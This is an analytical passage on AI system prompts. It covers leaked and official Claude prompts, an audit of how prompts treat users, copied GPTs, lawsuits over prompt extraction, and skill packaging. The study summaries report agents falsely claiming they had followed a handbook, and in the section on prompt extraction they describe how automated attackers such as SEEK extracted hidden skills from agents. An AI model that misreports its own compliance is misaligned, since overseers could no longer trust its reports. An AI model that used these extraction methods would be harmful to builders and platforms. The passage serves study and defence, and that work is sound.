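Anthropic's official prompts for Claude give a different impression of its instructions than the leaked ones do, because the leaks add some 11,000 words about tools. Tools take up 17.1% of the official text on average and 57.2% of the leaked text, while the share for safety policy falls from 34.5% to 8.9%. The leaked prompts still contain more about safety, with averages that work out to about 1,800 words per prompt, compared with 1,060 in the official ones.

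An earlier count by hand supports this. In *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig examined a leaked 16,739-word prompt for Claude 3.7 and judged that nearly 80% of it concerned tools. Descriptions of 14 tools formed the largest part.

The unpublished sections also contain rules of conduct. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared the official text with a leak and found 6,471 tokens of search instructions that Anthropic had left out. These limited Claude to one quotation of under 15 words per reply and barred it from ever admitting to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it. A keyword program might well classify these rules as tool instructions because they appear among search directions, but they also affect what users can get and what Claude will tell them.

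The official prompts can mislead even a careful reader about what has changed. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older one let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after a warning, and the newer one didn't mention this. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model described a separate block after the core prompt, with detailed rules for ending conversations. A model's account of its own prompt is not proof, but Anthropic probably moved the rule to a part it doesn't publish.

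Only Anthropic publishes a dated archive that allows such a comparison, so the result may not hold for other companies.

### Changes between versions

Claude's prompt probably changes less from one release to the next than leaked copies suggest, because the copies don't always contain the same sections. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the leaked prompt grew by 6,987 words and the official one by 859.

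Some of the changes are temporary fixes. The prompt for Claude 3.7 told the model to number the letters of a word before counting them, because people enjoyed tricking chatbots with letter-counting questions. The prompt for Claude 4 dropped this rule. Breunig concluded that Anthropic had used the prompt as a quick fix and then trained the next model to avoid miscounting letters.

Willison's tests support this only in part. Claude Sonnet 4 counted letters correctly without the rule. Anthropic had also dropped an instruction about altered versions of well-known riddles, but the new model still failed on these, even with the instruction restored. A missing rule may mean that training solved the problem, or that the rule never worked.

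Prompts can also accumulate conflicting instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found that 286 of the 407 files contained instructions to be both brief and thorough, and that 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions may apply to different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The researchers recommend that companies track versions of their prompts and test them after each change, as they would with software.

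### An audit of how prompts treat users

Lin and colleagues audited the prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 chatbots and 25 coding assistants, using a method called Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance (AISPA). The prompts came from six public collections. The auditors went through each prompt instruction by instruction, using eight criteria to score an instruction +1 if it protected users and −1 if it worked against them. The table paraphrases examples from real prompts.

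| Criterion | Protective (+1) | Problematic (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about being an AI | Don't imply having a body or a life outside the chat | Never admit to being an AI model |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Ignore a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Work personal information into replies without explaining it |
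| Safe actions | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command shows no output, assume it worked |
| User's control | Do what the user asked and no more | Steer the conversation to new topics unasked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above users' requests | Allow violent sexual fiction without restriction |
| Preventing harm | If a user mentions distress, address it instead of giving the requested information | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
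| Fairness | Stay polite and neutral | Speak freely even if the result is offensive |

#### Scoring

The team excluded from scoring what it calls *core logic*, the instructions a product needs to work. For example, the auditors don't score an instruction to save users' preferences with a memory tool, but if it ends with a ban on saving sensitive information, they score the ban.

Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed instructions and scores. Six trained annotators then removed weak proposals and added instructions the model had missed, and three experts decided the final labels. The team kept a score of −1 only if all three experts agreed, because it thought a false accusation would do more harm than a missed one.

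The final set has 2,420 scores (2,346 positive and 74 negative) for 1,818 instructions, because an instruction can fall under several criteria. The paper's abstract gives 3,249 instructions, but there is no explanation for this number in the results.

#### Findings

All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, and 21 had at least one under each of the eight criteria. But 34 products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. The most common kind, in 18.2% of products, took control away from the user. Many of these instructions told coding assistants and other agents to carry out a plan without asking for confirmation.

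The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025, which Lin and colleagues regard as progress. Prompts grew even faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to 1.3 or fewer. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth.

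Anthropic ranked first among the companies, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice ranked last, with 2.0 and 3.0. The rankings favour long prompts, which have more room for protective sentences, and Anthropic's are among the longest. An Anthropic model also made the first selection, which could have introduced bias. The human reviewers may have corrected it, and repeating that stage with another company's model would show whether they did.

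Some of the labels are debatable. The instruction to assume that a command worked is probably a workaround for terminals that fail to return output, and an agent that stopped every time this happened might be less useful. The experts also set aside 29 instructions from 15 products as borderline. One was to imitate a human as closely as possible, and another was never to suggest ending the conversation.

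There is moderate evidence that the prompts are authentic. Lin and colleagues found 50 of the 88 prompts in another collection, and for 22 of these the two copies overlapped by more than 70%, though collectors also copy from one another. The maintainers of the collections told the team that they repeat extractions and check whether the results agree.

### Configuration or policy

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Patsakis and colleagues measured how much of the text serves each purpose. Lin and colleagues deliberately left out most of the text about tools and checked whether a prompt contains any instruction that helps or harms users. A prompt that is 80% tool directions can still contain a sentence that users would object to.

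Suppose the merchant behind Cellar Guide, the invented wine assistant, had put the rule about the house label in the middle of a 300-word paragraph on searching the stock list. The program that Patsakis and colleagues used would probably label the whole paragraph as tool text. The AISPA auditors would skip the search directions, pick out the 11-word rule and perhaps mark it as working against the user.

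The studies disagree about instructions that let an agent act without asking the user. Patsakis and colleagues treat these instructions as a description of what the agent may do, and use them to score its autonomy. Lin and colleagues see them as taking a decision away from the user. Both descriptions are accurate. A setting that lets software delete files without confirmation is also a decision about who controls the computer, so calling such instructions configuration doesn't make them neutral.

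The length of an instruction is a poor guide to its effect. When xAI told Grok in July 2025 not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Fortune (2025) reported an apparent shift to the right in its answers. After Grok posted extremist statements, xAI blamed a few instructions in the system prompt and removed them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*. A company has some interest in blaming text it can delete, but if xAI's account is right, a few sentences changed Grok's answers more than thousands of words about tools could.

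Patsakis and colleagues accept that a single sentence can be decisive. Their evidence is strongest against treating a whole leaked prompt as a statement of values, while AISPA gives reason to look for particular sentences. Neither study shows why a company wrote those sentences.

Governments have begun to use system prompts as evidence of compliance. A US executive order lets companies selling language models to federal agencies disclose the system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides that evaluators should receive the prompt. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) examine both documents in *Prompt Governance?* and warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a product breaks the rules even though its prompt meets them.

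### What a prompt cannot show

#### Training

Much of a model's behavior comes from training, which the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic trains Claude with *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), a long description of the values and behavior it wants. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If an operator told Claude to deny it, the prompt would contain that instruction but not Claude's training against it.

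Some prompt lines make sense only to someone who knows how training affected the model, so a person who finds one in a leak can only guess at its cause. For example, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to curb GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had trained its models for an optional "Nerdy" personality and had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to replies without that personality.

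A model can also do things that nobody told it to do. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. According to an xAI explanation quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for its maker's instead. xAI later changed the prompt, but the earlier text, whether leaked or published, would not have revealed the problem.

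#### Safeguards outside the model

Companies also put limits into the software around a model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes safety training for its coding model and a sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what the agent can reach), neither of which depends on instructions in the prompt.

Comparing companies by their prompts alone is therefore risky. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of three coding agents, found that Claude Code's prompt had 78,000 characters, Codex's 22,000 and Google's Gemini CLI's 27,000. It attributes the difference to how much each company leaves to tool definitions, training and program code. AISPA's method would give +1 to a company that merely asked the model to avoid dangerous commands, but no credit to one that blocked them in code.

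#### Obedience

Commercial products, like store assistants, may break some of the rules in their prompts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. With 80 or more rules, no model wrote an essay that satisfied them all. Commercial prompts are easier to follow in one respect, because most of their rules apply only in certain situations.

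In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 tasks closer to office work, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agents had to find and read the handbooks as files rather than receiving them in the system prompt, so the results only suggest how well models follow a long prompt. A program checked an average of 12.7 requirements per task, including the handbook's prohibitions. The best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of its attempts.

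That could happen even if agents obeyed each rule quite well. An agent that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them in about 36% of attempts. But the failures were not all slips of memory, since some agents carried out a check that the handbook required and then acted against the result, and some reported that they had followed the handbook when they hadn't.

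## Who is harmed by a leak and who learns from it

Anyone who obtains an assistant's instructions can paste them into a new assistant and publish it as their own. Two large surveys of OpenAI's store looked for signs of copying and both found many similar assistants, but neither shows that leaks were the cause.

### Duplicated assistants

Zhang and colleagues searched the store for the names of the most used GPTs and compared each GPT with the search results. They counted two GPTs with the same name as duplicates if their descriptions were identical, and as similar if the descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Of the 7,706 GPTs in their study, 701 (9.1%) had at least one duplicate or similar GPT. Far fewer had exact duplicates (135 had one and 21 had two).

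The researchers blame leaked prompts for the lookalikes, but a GPT's name and description are public, so anyone can copy them without extracting the prompt. Comparing the GPTs' instructions with those of the lookalikes would have been a better test, but the team did not do this, although it had recovered the instructions of most of the 7,706 GPTs.

In one of the paper's examples, three GPTs have the same name, description, icon and creator name, so they are probably one builder's assistant published three times rather than stolen copies. In another, the description of a GPT called "AutoExpert (Academic) Improved" closely paraphrases that of the more popular "AutoExpert (Academic)". This looks more like copying, but the copier may have worked only from the public page. The search would also have missed anyone who stole instructions and gave the copy a new name.

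*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* sorted the instructions into 106 groups by content and compared those within each group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. The researchers found 119 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Twelve of these also scored above 0.95 on two measures of shared wording, and the researchers call them identical. Ten of the twelve pairs were no longer accessible in the store. The GPTs in the other two pairs all helped people improve their writing.

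The 119 pairs involve at most 238 GPTs, or 2.4% of those whose instructions the team had recovered, and the twelve identical pairs involve at most 24. These numbers understate how common duplicates are, because the team tested only a tenth of the GPTs on its list. In a random sample of that size, both members of a pair would appear only about one time in a hundred, so twelve identical pairs could mean about 1,200 in the full list. This estimate is very rough, since five builders who used the same text would account for ten pairs.

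Instructions can also be similar for innocent reasons. Builders can take a prompt from a public collection of donated ones, or let OpenAI's drafting chatbot write the text in its usual layout. The platform's standard opening, which can run to 88 words, may also have raised the scores, since the recovered texts included it and the paper doesn't mention removing it before the comparison. With that opening included, two GPTs with completely different five-word instructions could share over 90% of their words. The researchers acknowledge that very short instructions produced high scores without any real copying.

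A builder could get better evidence by putting a harmless but unique phrase in the instructions and watching for it in other assistants. Neither team looked for such traces or measured whether any original had lost users to a copy.

Copying an assistant is easy. Shadow assistants built from extracted instructions answer almost exactly as the originals do. Zhang and colleagues also combined the leaked instructions of two GPTs, one that designs logos and one that describes a picture and redraws it. They pasted the second text after the first and added a phrase that let the user switch between them. They don't report how well the combination worked.

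Lookalikes can harm users as well as builders. Someone who searches for a GPT by name may open the wrong one, which could be malicious. At the time, the official store's only sign of popularity was the number of conversations. For more than three quarters of the GPTs with lookalikes, the closest lookalike's count was within about 100 of the original's.

### Exposed files and secrets

The clearest early case of harm involved a GPT that the salary-comparison site Levels.fyi published in November 2023, within days of the launch of GPTs. It drew graphs from a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies. *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (The Decoder, 2023) reported that users could download the spreadsheet by asking for it. The Decoder's writer tried this on their own GPT and got the file with one request.

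InfoQ's *Custom GPTs from OpenAI May Leak Sensitive Information* quotes Zuhayeer Musa, creator of the Levels.fyi assistant, as saying he had uploaded only a "limited subset" of the company's data. The damage was therefore probably small, but a firm that had uploaded its customer records would have been much worse off. By 14 November, OpenAI was warning builders during upload that conversations could include the contents of their files and that users could download the files if the code-running tool was on.

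OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and access keys out of it. A leaked password is more dangerous than a leaked rule because it can let a stranger into another system. Developers who follow this advice also need to replace instructions such as "show prices only to managers" with a program that checks who the user is before the model receives the prices.

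Zhang and colleagues similarly advise builders to keep private data behind an outside service and let the assistant request only what it needs. They got assistants to disclose the technical details of such services in 81 of 202 cases. But knowing a service's address usually wasn't enough to get its data, because the service also required credentials.

This helps less when builders regard the wording itself as their asset, because a model can't follow instructions that it doesn't receive. But they can move some of the work into a service. The merchant behind Cellar Guide, the invented wine assistant, could have a server rank the wines and send the model a list with the house label already at the top. The merchant would be safer because the instructions would contain no rule about the house label, but a visitor who extracted them would no longer learn that the recommendations were biased.

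A builder whose asset is a carefully written persona or teaching method can't move it in this way. The builder has to assume that competitors may read the text, and so has to compete on something else, such as data, reputation or frequent improvements.

### Lawsuits over extracted prompts

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, brought three lawsuits in US federal courts in 2025 that could have led to a ruling on whether extraction is legal. All three ended without such a ruling.

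| Defendant | Filed | Main allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | It tried to extract the assistant's system prompt | OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | It tried to extract the system prompt | Settled by October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | It asked over 600 questions to build an imitation | Settlement announced in October 2025 |

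In the first case, OpenEvidence accused a Pathway co-founder of using disguised requests to try to get OpenEvidence's "full prompt with exemplars", meaning the instructions and their examples. Doximity then bought Pathway. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity.

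That case got further. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, a guide for AI developers by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the defendants admitted sending queries about the system prompt. They argued that a text anyone could request was not secret, and that OpenEvidence had described only attempts to get it. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its claim for breach of contract. The court later let that claim proceed despite a motion to dismiss, without deciding whether there had been a breach. Hughes (2026) reported the settlement on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

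The dispute with Veracity was more about reconstruction than extraction. OpenEvidence accused Veracity of imitating its assistant by using the assistant's ordinary answers, which it did not claim were trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that the two companies had settled and expected to agree on final terms within 30 days.

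#### Trade secrets

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and others can't readily find it out by proper means. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* explains that prompts are hard to protect this way because the law allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made.

Kilpatrick, another law firm, notes in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that no court has decided whether extracting a prompt is theft or lawful reverse engineering, but it considers theft the better reading of existing cases. Ropes & Gray is more cautious, concluding in *Is Your Secret Safe with AI?* (2026) that unauthorized extraction "may still support" a claim.

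According to Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, companies have compared their assistants' instructions to the source code of ordinary software, which a firm can protect as a trade secret while selling the program to the public. The comparison is weakened by the fact that many assistants output their instructions on request, while ordinary software doesn't usually print its source code when a customer asks. Most store builders had not included a secrecy clause, so they would find it hard to show that they had taken reasonable steps to keep their instructions secret. A company whose assistant refused several times before a disguised request succeeded would probably have a stronger case.

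#### Copyright and contracts

Copyright is likely to help builders even less. It protects the wording of a text but not the method it describes, so a competitor can reword leaked instructions. Because US law also requires a human author, instructions that OpenAI's drafting chatbot wrote from a builder's brief request may have little or no protection.

Steptoe recommends terms of use that expressly forbid extraction. This suits a company like OpenEvidence, whose users agree to its terms directly. People who use a GPT have signed up with OpenAI and usually have no contract with the builder. If they break OpenAI's rules, the builder may have to rely on OpenAI to enforce them.

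### Assistants that collect users' data

Researchers have used assistants' hidden configuration to check what happens to users' data. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* examined 1,568 GPTs connected to outside services. A GPT asks for permission before it contacts such a service, but users often don't know what it will send or why. OpenAI tells users that it does not verify how these services handle user data.

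The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to read the service descriptions taken from browser traffic and sort the requested data into four kinds: personal identity, conversation, finance and health. By this classification, 738 of the GPTs (47%) sent conversational information, such as the user's question, to an outside service.

A service that searches for papers or flights has to receive the user's query, so this number is less alarming than it may seem. The risk is that people include private details in their questions without realizing another company will receive them. The service descriptions were enough to establish the finding without leaked instructions.

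The researchers did use leaked instructions in the next step, to judge whether each assistant needed the data it collected. The model compared the instructions of 1,293 GPTs with their service descriptions and flagged 18. The researchers checked these by hand. They confirmed eight, rejected four as errors, could not reach the services of another four, and found that one required an account. These numbers add up to 17, so one flagged GPT is unaccounted for in the paper.

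Six of the eight GPTs collected email addresses, although the field was optional in three of them. The most worrying GPT created online résumés and asked users for a password, even though the service generated its own. Some people would probably have typed a password they also used elsewhere.

Other cases among the eight are debatable. One GPT that wrote personalized LinkedIn messages asked which company the user worked for, which could well be useful in such a message. But the researchers checked only the GPTs that the model had flagged, so they would not have noticed any that it missed.

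Eight out of 1,293 is only 0.6%, and an assistant's public description might have been enough to judge some of the eight. Leaked instructions are more valuable for finding rules that users can't otherwise see, such as the problematic instructions that Lin and colleagues found in the prompts of 34 commercial products.

### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people what they thought of system prompts, using real examples of the seven topics from their study of 1,309 prompts. The results describe the participants, not the people who wrote or used those prompts.

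Of the participants, 43% had known that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected that something like them existed, and 12% had been unaware of them. After reading an explanation, 68% definitely wanted some transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. Those who said it depended often mentioned medical, legal or financial advice, or a refusal that seemed unreasonable.

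Not everyone who wanted transparency wanted to see the full prompt. It was the most popular form of disclosure but got only 27% of the choices, followed by a summary with 23%. Most participants wanted this information when they first used a product, and many also wanted it after an update or in the settings.

Most participants considered security risks (73%) and possible misuse (57%) valid reasons for secrecy. They gave the least weight to companies' legal liability and brand protection. One participant said that transparency might be a problem for the company but was "no concern of mine".

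The participants' greatest worry about system prompts was bias. Some suspected that companies would use them to steer answers toward their own interests, as the merchant did with Cellar Guide. Most (79%) wanted some influence over the prompt, though only 8% wanted to edit it freely.

The survey is good evidence that informed users are interested, but weaker evidence about the general public. It was small, and 44% of participants used AI at least daily. People may also ask for information they would never read. The questions were about AI systems in general, so the answers don't show how people would weigh their curiosity against the interests of an individual builder who had spent weeks on a GPT.

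### Between secrecy and full disclosure

Builders have a strong claim to keep hidden text confidential when its value comes from their skill. Someone who has worked out a good way to teach German grammar gains from keeping the wording private, and users can judge the lessons without reading it. But if a rule changes the advice users receive and they have no practical way to detect it, their claim to see it outweighs the builder's claim to confidentiality.

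An operator can disclose a rule without publishing the prompt, so these claims conflict less than they seem to. Cellar Guide's public description could say that the assistant recommends the merchant's own label first when it suits the dish. This would tell visitors the one thing that mattered to them while revealing almost nothing to competitors.

The survey results suggest that larger companies could do something similar. When participants chose particular topics for disclosure, they picked safety and the quality of answers most often and technical operation least often (7.6%). Most of the words in leaked commercial prompts are about tools, so a company could keep much of its prompt private and still publish what users most want to see.

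When a company publishes its own prompts, it decides what to leave out. Anthropic's published prompts for Claude omitted search instructions that also limited what Claude could quote and admit. An outside auditor could read the full text in confidence and report any rules that worked against users. The auditor would also need to test the product, since the model may not follow its prompt and some rules may be in other software.

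The platform already has the instructions of all the several hundred thousand assistants in its store, which are too many for a team of auditors to read by hand. It could search them automatically for undisclosed promotion, have people check the results, and put a notice on the page of any assistant where they confirm it. Builders would not have to reveal their wording to anyone new, but users would have to trust the platform's judgment.

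Steptoe notes that EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", even when a company claims a trade secret. That right applies to automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refusal of credit. It is unlikely to cover a wine recommendation, and an explanation of the logic does not have to include the prompt.

### The ethics of using leaked prompts

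Researchers who extract builders' instructions are carrying out the same kind of leak they warn others about, and they have handled the results in different ways. Yu and colleagues deleted the material they had extracted in 2023. This protected the builders but prevented anyone else from checking the team's judgments or studying the texts later.

In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, the researchers kept the instructions for research only and promised not to publish their copies of other people's assistants. They also planned to report the risky GPTs to OpenAI and to share their attack requests only with people who agreed to use them for research. This last safeguard was weak from the start, because the paper prints ten of the requests.

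Zhang and colleagues planned to release their tools and data when their paper was published. In their ethics statement, they explain that the web pages they collected were public and contained no sensitive information. The statement does not discuss the system prompts they obtained by questioning the assistants, although those prompts were not public and the paper recommends protecting them.

Neumann and colleagues used official prompts and texts that others had already put online, and released the resulting data set. Some leaked texts contained details about the people who had extracted them, such as a username and a city, and the team removed these details when cleaning the data.

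Reusing a public prompt does less harm than extracting a new one, but it can still do some. A builder may persuade one collector to delete a prompt and then find it in a research archive that many others have downloaded. A clean, searchable data set is also easier to copy from than a folder of untidy files. Probably few builders agreed to have their prompts included in such archives or data sets.

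Publishing the full texts lets other people check the research. Anyone who doubts how Neumann and colleagues sorted the prompts can read them, which is impossible when a team has deleted its material. Researchers could get much of this benefit with less risk by publishing their counts and code openly and giving the full texts only to other researchers who agree not to republish them. In either case, they should remove passwords and personal data, and warn the builder if a password may still work.

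The retirement of GPTs makes these choices a little easier, since instructions for an assistant that no longer runs are usually worth less to a competitor. But some builders will reuse them in a new product, so publishing old instructions can still do harm.

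## Whether packaged skills keep instructions secret

Builders who want to keep an assistant after OpenAI retires GPTs can move its instructions into a *skill*, a package that an AI agent loads for a particular task. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools. A skill's text may be easier to read than a GPT's instructions or much harder to get at, depending on how the builder delivers the skill. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that even a skill whose files never leave the seller's servers can be copied.

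### What a skill contains

According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, a skill is a folder that always includes a text file named SKILL.md and can also hold reference documents, templates and scripts. SKILL.md gives the skill's name, a description of when to use it, and the instructions. OpenAI recommends adding scripts only for work that needs exact computation or file processing. A *plugin* is the larger package that people find and install in ChatGPT. It can contain one or more skills, a connection to a server the developer runs, or both.

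OpenAI's *Skills* explains that the model at first sees little more than each skill's name and description. It loads the full instructions when a request matches the description or when the user invokes the skill directly. The agent then follows the instructions, opening reference files and running scripts as needed.

A GPT's instructions are at the start of every conversation, whereas a skill's are loaded only when needed. This saves space but gives little secrecy, because once an agent has loaded SKILL.md, the model can copy from it just as it can from a GPT's instructions. If the invented Cellar Guide assistant were a skill, a question about roast lamb would be enough to load the merchant's rule about the house label.

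### What moves from a GPT to a plugin

OpenAI offers builders a tool that turns a GPT into a plugin. The German-language guide *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists what the tool carries over, based on a 7 December review of OpenAI's migration advice. The software company Visla describes where the GPT's main parts end up.

| Part of the GPT | After migration |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill |
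| Knowledge files | Become reference files |
| Connected apps | Can move to the plugin |
| Custom actions | Don't transfer, so the builder has to rebuild them |
| Choice of model | Lost |
| Sharing settings | Lost, and the plugin starts out private |

The tool uses the last published version of the GPT, so a builder should publish any changes before migrating. After migration, OpenAI makes the original GPT read-only, but it keeps running until its retirement date.

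A public GPT's instructions are more likely to survive migration than its users' access. A thread about access after migration in the builders' section of OpenAI's forum had 112 replies by 18 November, while no other recent thread there had more than eight.

When a GPT is converted into a skill, a secrecy clause presumably carries over with the rest of the instructions, but it has no purpose in a file the recipient can open. In *The Great CustomGPT Exodus*, Rasmussen describes converting several GPTs into skills for use on a private computer and deleting the clauses that told the assistants to withhold their prompts, because those clauses only used up tokens there.

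### Whether people who install a plugin can read it

OpenAI's two main user guides don't establish whether packaged skills keep their instructions secret. *Plugins in ChatGPT* tells users to select a plugin and review "its description, skills, apps, and setup requirements" before they install it. That could mean reading each skill in full or seeing only a list of names and descriptions. The guide also says that access to a shared plugin doesn't include permission to edit it, but doesn't say whether recipients can open the text.

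Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces can view and download the skills that members have created, according to OpenAI's guide *Skills in ChatGPT*. The guide doesn't state whether an ordinary member who installs a colleague's skill can read it too.

Anyone who wants a plugin in OpenAI's public directory has to upload it as a ZIP file with the skills inside. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* tells developers to leave secrets out of that file, and says that the logins they supply for reviewers stay outside "the public package". This advice is about passwords, not the confidentiality of instructions, but a builder would still be unwise to put anything in a public package that a competitor mustn't see.

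Letting people read skills also helps them spot risks, since a skill can contain code and can direct an agent that has access to someone's files or accounts. OpenAI scans uploaded skills for risky content, but it also advises users to review any skill they get from outside before uploading it, which they can only do if the files are readable.

If ChatGPT turns out not to show users a skill's text, the builder will be in much the same position as with a GPT, because users can still try to extract the instructions.

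### Skills as files and skills as a service

One way to sell a skill is to hand over its files, which hides nothing, because the buyer can open SKILL.md in any text editor. This is already common. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 90,368 published skills from 9,485 publishers at the end of March 2026. It also describes Claw Mart, a shop that sells skills as downloads and reported over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in earnings for creators, or only about $50 per listing. Since every customer receives the text, sellers there have to rely on copyright, licence terms and the low price rather than secrecy.

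The other way is to keep the skill on the seller's own servers and sell the results. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Skill-as-a-Service" and names firms that sell specialised work this way, including Harvey in law and Dropzone in computer security. Customers see the finished work but not the instructions behind it. According to the paper, such firms' terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its output to build a rival.

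Plugins can keep expertise in the package or on a server, but OpenAI's rules give commercial builders a reason to prefer the server. According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, a plugin may not sell digital products or services, but users may sign in to an account they already pay for elsewhere. A builder who wants to earn money from expertise can therefore keep it behind a login, whereas a skill in the package would be free to everyone who installs the plugin.

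### Experiments that asked for the text

Two of the 2026 studies tried to make agents disclose their skills. In April, Wang and colleagues tested three commercial agent architectures and five models. They had a model write ten basic requests, then varied each by adding one of three pretexts or none, and one of two supporting formats or none. This gave 12 versions of each request, or 120 requests in all. They scored the replies against the true SKILL.md in four ways, from an exact match to another model's judgment of how much had leaked.

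The team found that skills were often easy to extract. Protective wording of the kind builders add to prompts helped only to a limited extent. The researchers' own defences, which check the request, strengthen the agent's instructions and filter the reply, reduced leakage substantially. The researchers still considered them insufficient, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. If a defence stopped 98% of attempts, an attacker who made 120 independent attempts would still have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

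In this experiment, the researchers installed publicly available skills in general-purpose agents. In October, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) went further in *SEEK* and tested the skills that working products already used. They became interested in the problem when a science agent, asked only to reproduce its results, disclosed three program files and 2,768 characters of internal instructions.

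The researchers chose 40 skills on eight platforms that help scientists plan and run analyses. Every platform leaked at least one skill, and four leaked all of theirs in response to a single direct request. An automated attacker that could adjust its approach over up to 20 attempts obtained at least 83.3% of the skills on seven of the eight platforms.

These figures need some interpretation. Five of the platforms are open-source, so their developers may have had little reason to guard the text. For these platforms the researchers could compare replies with the true skill, and they averaged three scores:

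S = (ROUGE-L + cosine similarity + model's judgment) / 3

ROUGE-L measures shared wording by the longest common subsequence. A combined score of 0.7 or more counted as a success. A reply could score only 0.30 for wording and still pass if it scored 0.95 for cosine similarity and 0.85 for the model's judgment, so a skill counted as "leaked" may be a close paraphrase.

The researchers didn't have the real instructions for the three closed platforms to compare against, so they repeated each attack and measured how well the replies agreed, sometimes combining that measure with the agent's stated confidence. As with *Just Ask*, agreement doesn't prove that a text is authentic, though a specialised science product is much more likely than a bare model to have hidden instructions.

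Gui and colleagues also built SEEK, an automated attacker that stores what it learns about a target and develops new approaches as it goes. On two platforms, SpatialAgent and Biomni, it succeeded with all 12 skills it tried. Its first success came on average 31.8% and 38.2% sooner, respectively, than the earlier automated attacker's. When the researchers added a confidentiality policy to a third platform, OpenScience, the policy blocked all three of their simpler methods, but SEEK still obtained one of the six skills. One success is too few to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a policy that passes a fixed set of tests isn't necessarily safe.

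### An experiment that only bought results

In Daydreaming, which Tsai and colleagues published in August, the attacker is a paying customer of a hosted service who knows only the skill's name and one-line description. Without ever asking for the skill, the attacker submits tasks the service is meant to perform and uses the results to write a new skill that does the same work. When two guesses about the hidden skill imply different results for a task, submitting that task can show which guess is wrong. Researchers reconstructed ordinary assistants in a similar way, but they asked each assistant about itself.

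The paper's main example is a service that examines security alerts. The seller's thresholds and lists of known threats stay hidden, but a customer can see which alerts the service treats as serious and how it explains them. After enough alerts, the customer can estimate the thresholds.

#### Share of benefit recovered

Tsai and colleagues judged a copied skill mainly by how well it worked. They set aside tasks that played no part in building the copy, and gave each result a score from 0 to 1. They then compared the average score U under three conditions: without any skill, with the original, and with the copy. The share of benefit recovered is

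(U with copy − U without skill) / (U with original − U without skill)

Suppose an agent scores 40 out of 100 without the skill, 80 with the original and 70 with the stolen copy. The original adds 40 points and the copy adds 30, so the copy recovers 30/40, or 75%, of the benefit.

Dividing 70 by 80 would give 87.5%, which overstates how much of the skill was recovered because it counts work that the model could do without it. By that calculation, even a copy that added nothing, with a score of 40, would appear to have recovered half of the skill.

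The measure is very sensitive to error when the original improves the score only slightly. If the original raised the score from 78 to 80, an error of one point in the copy's score would change the result by 50 percentage points. The average score can also stay high when the copy is missing instructions. For example, if the test tasks never call for a certain rule, leaving it out of the copy doesn't lower the score.

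#### What the attack recovered

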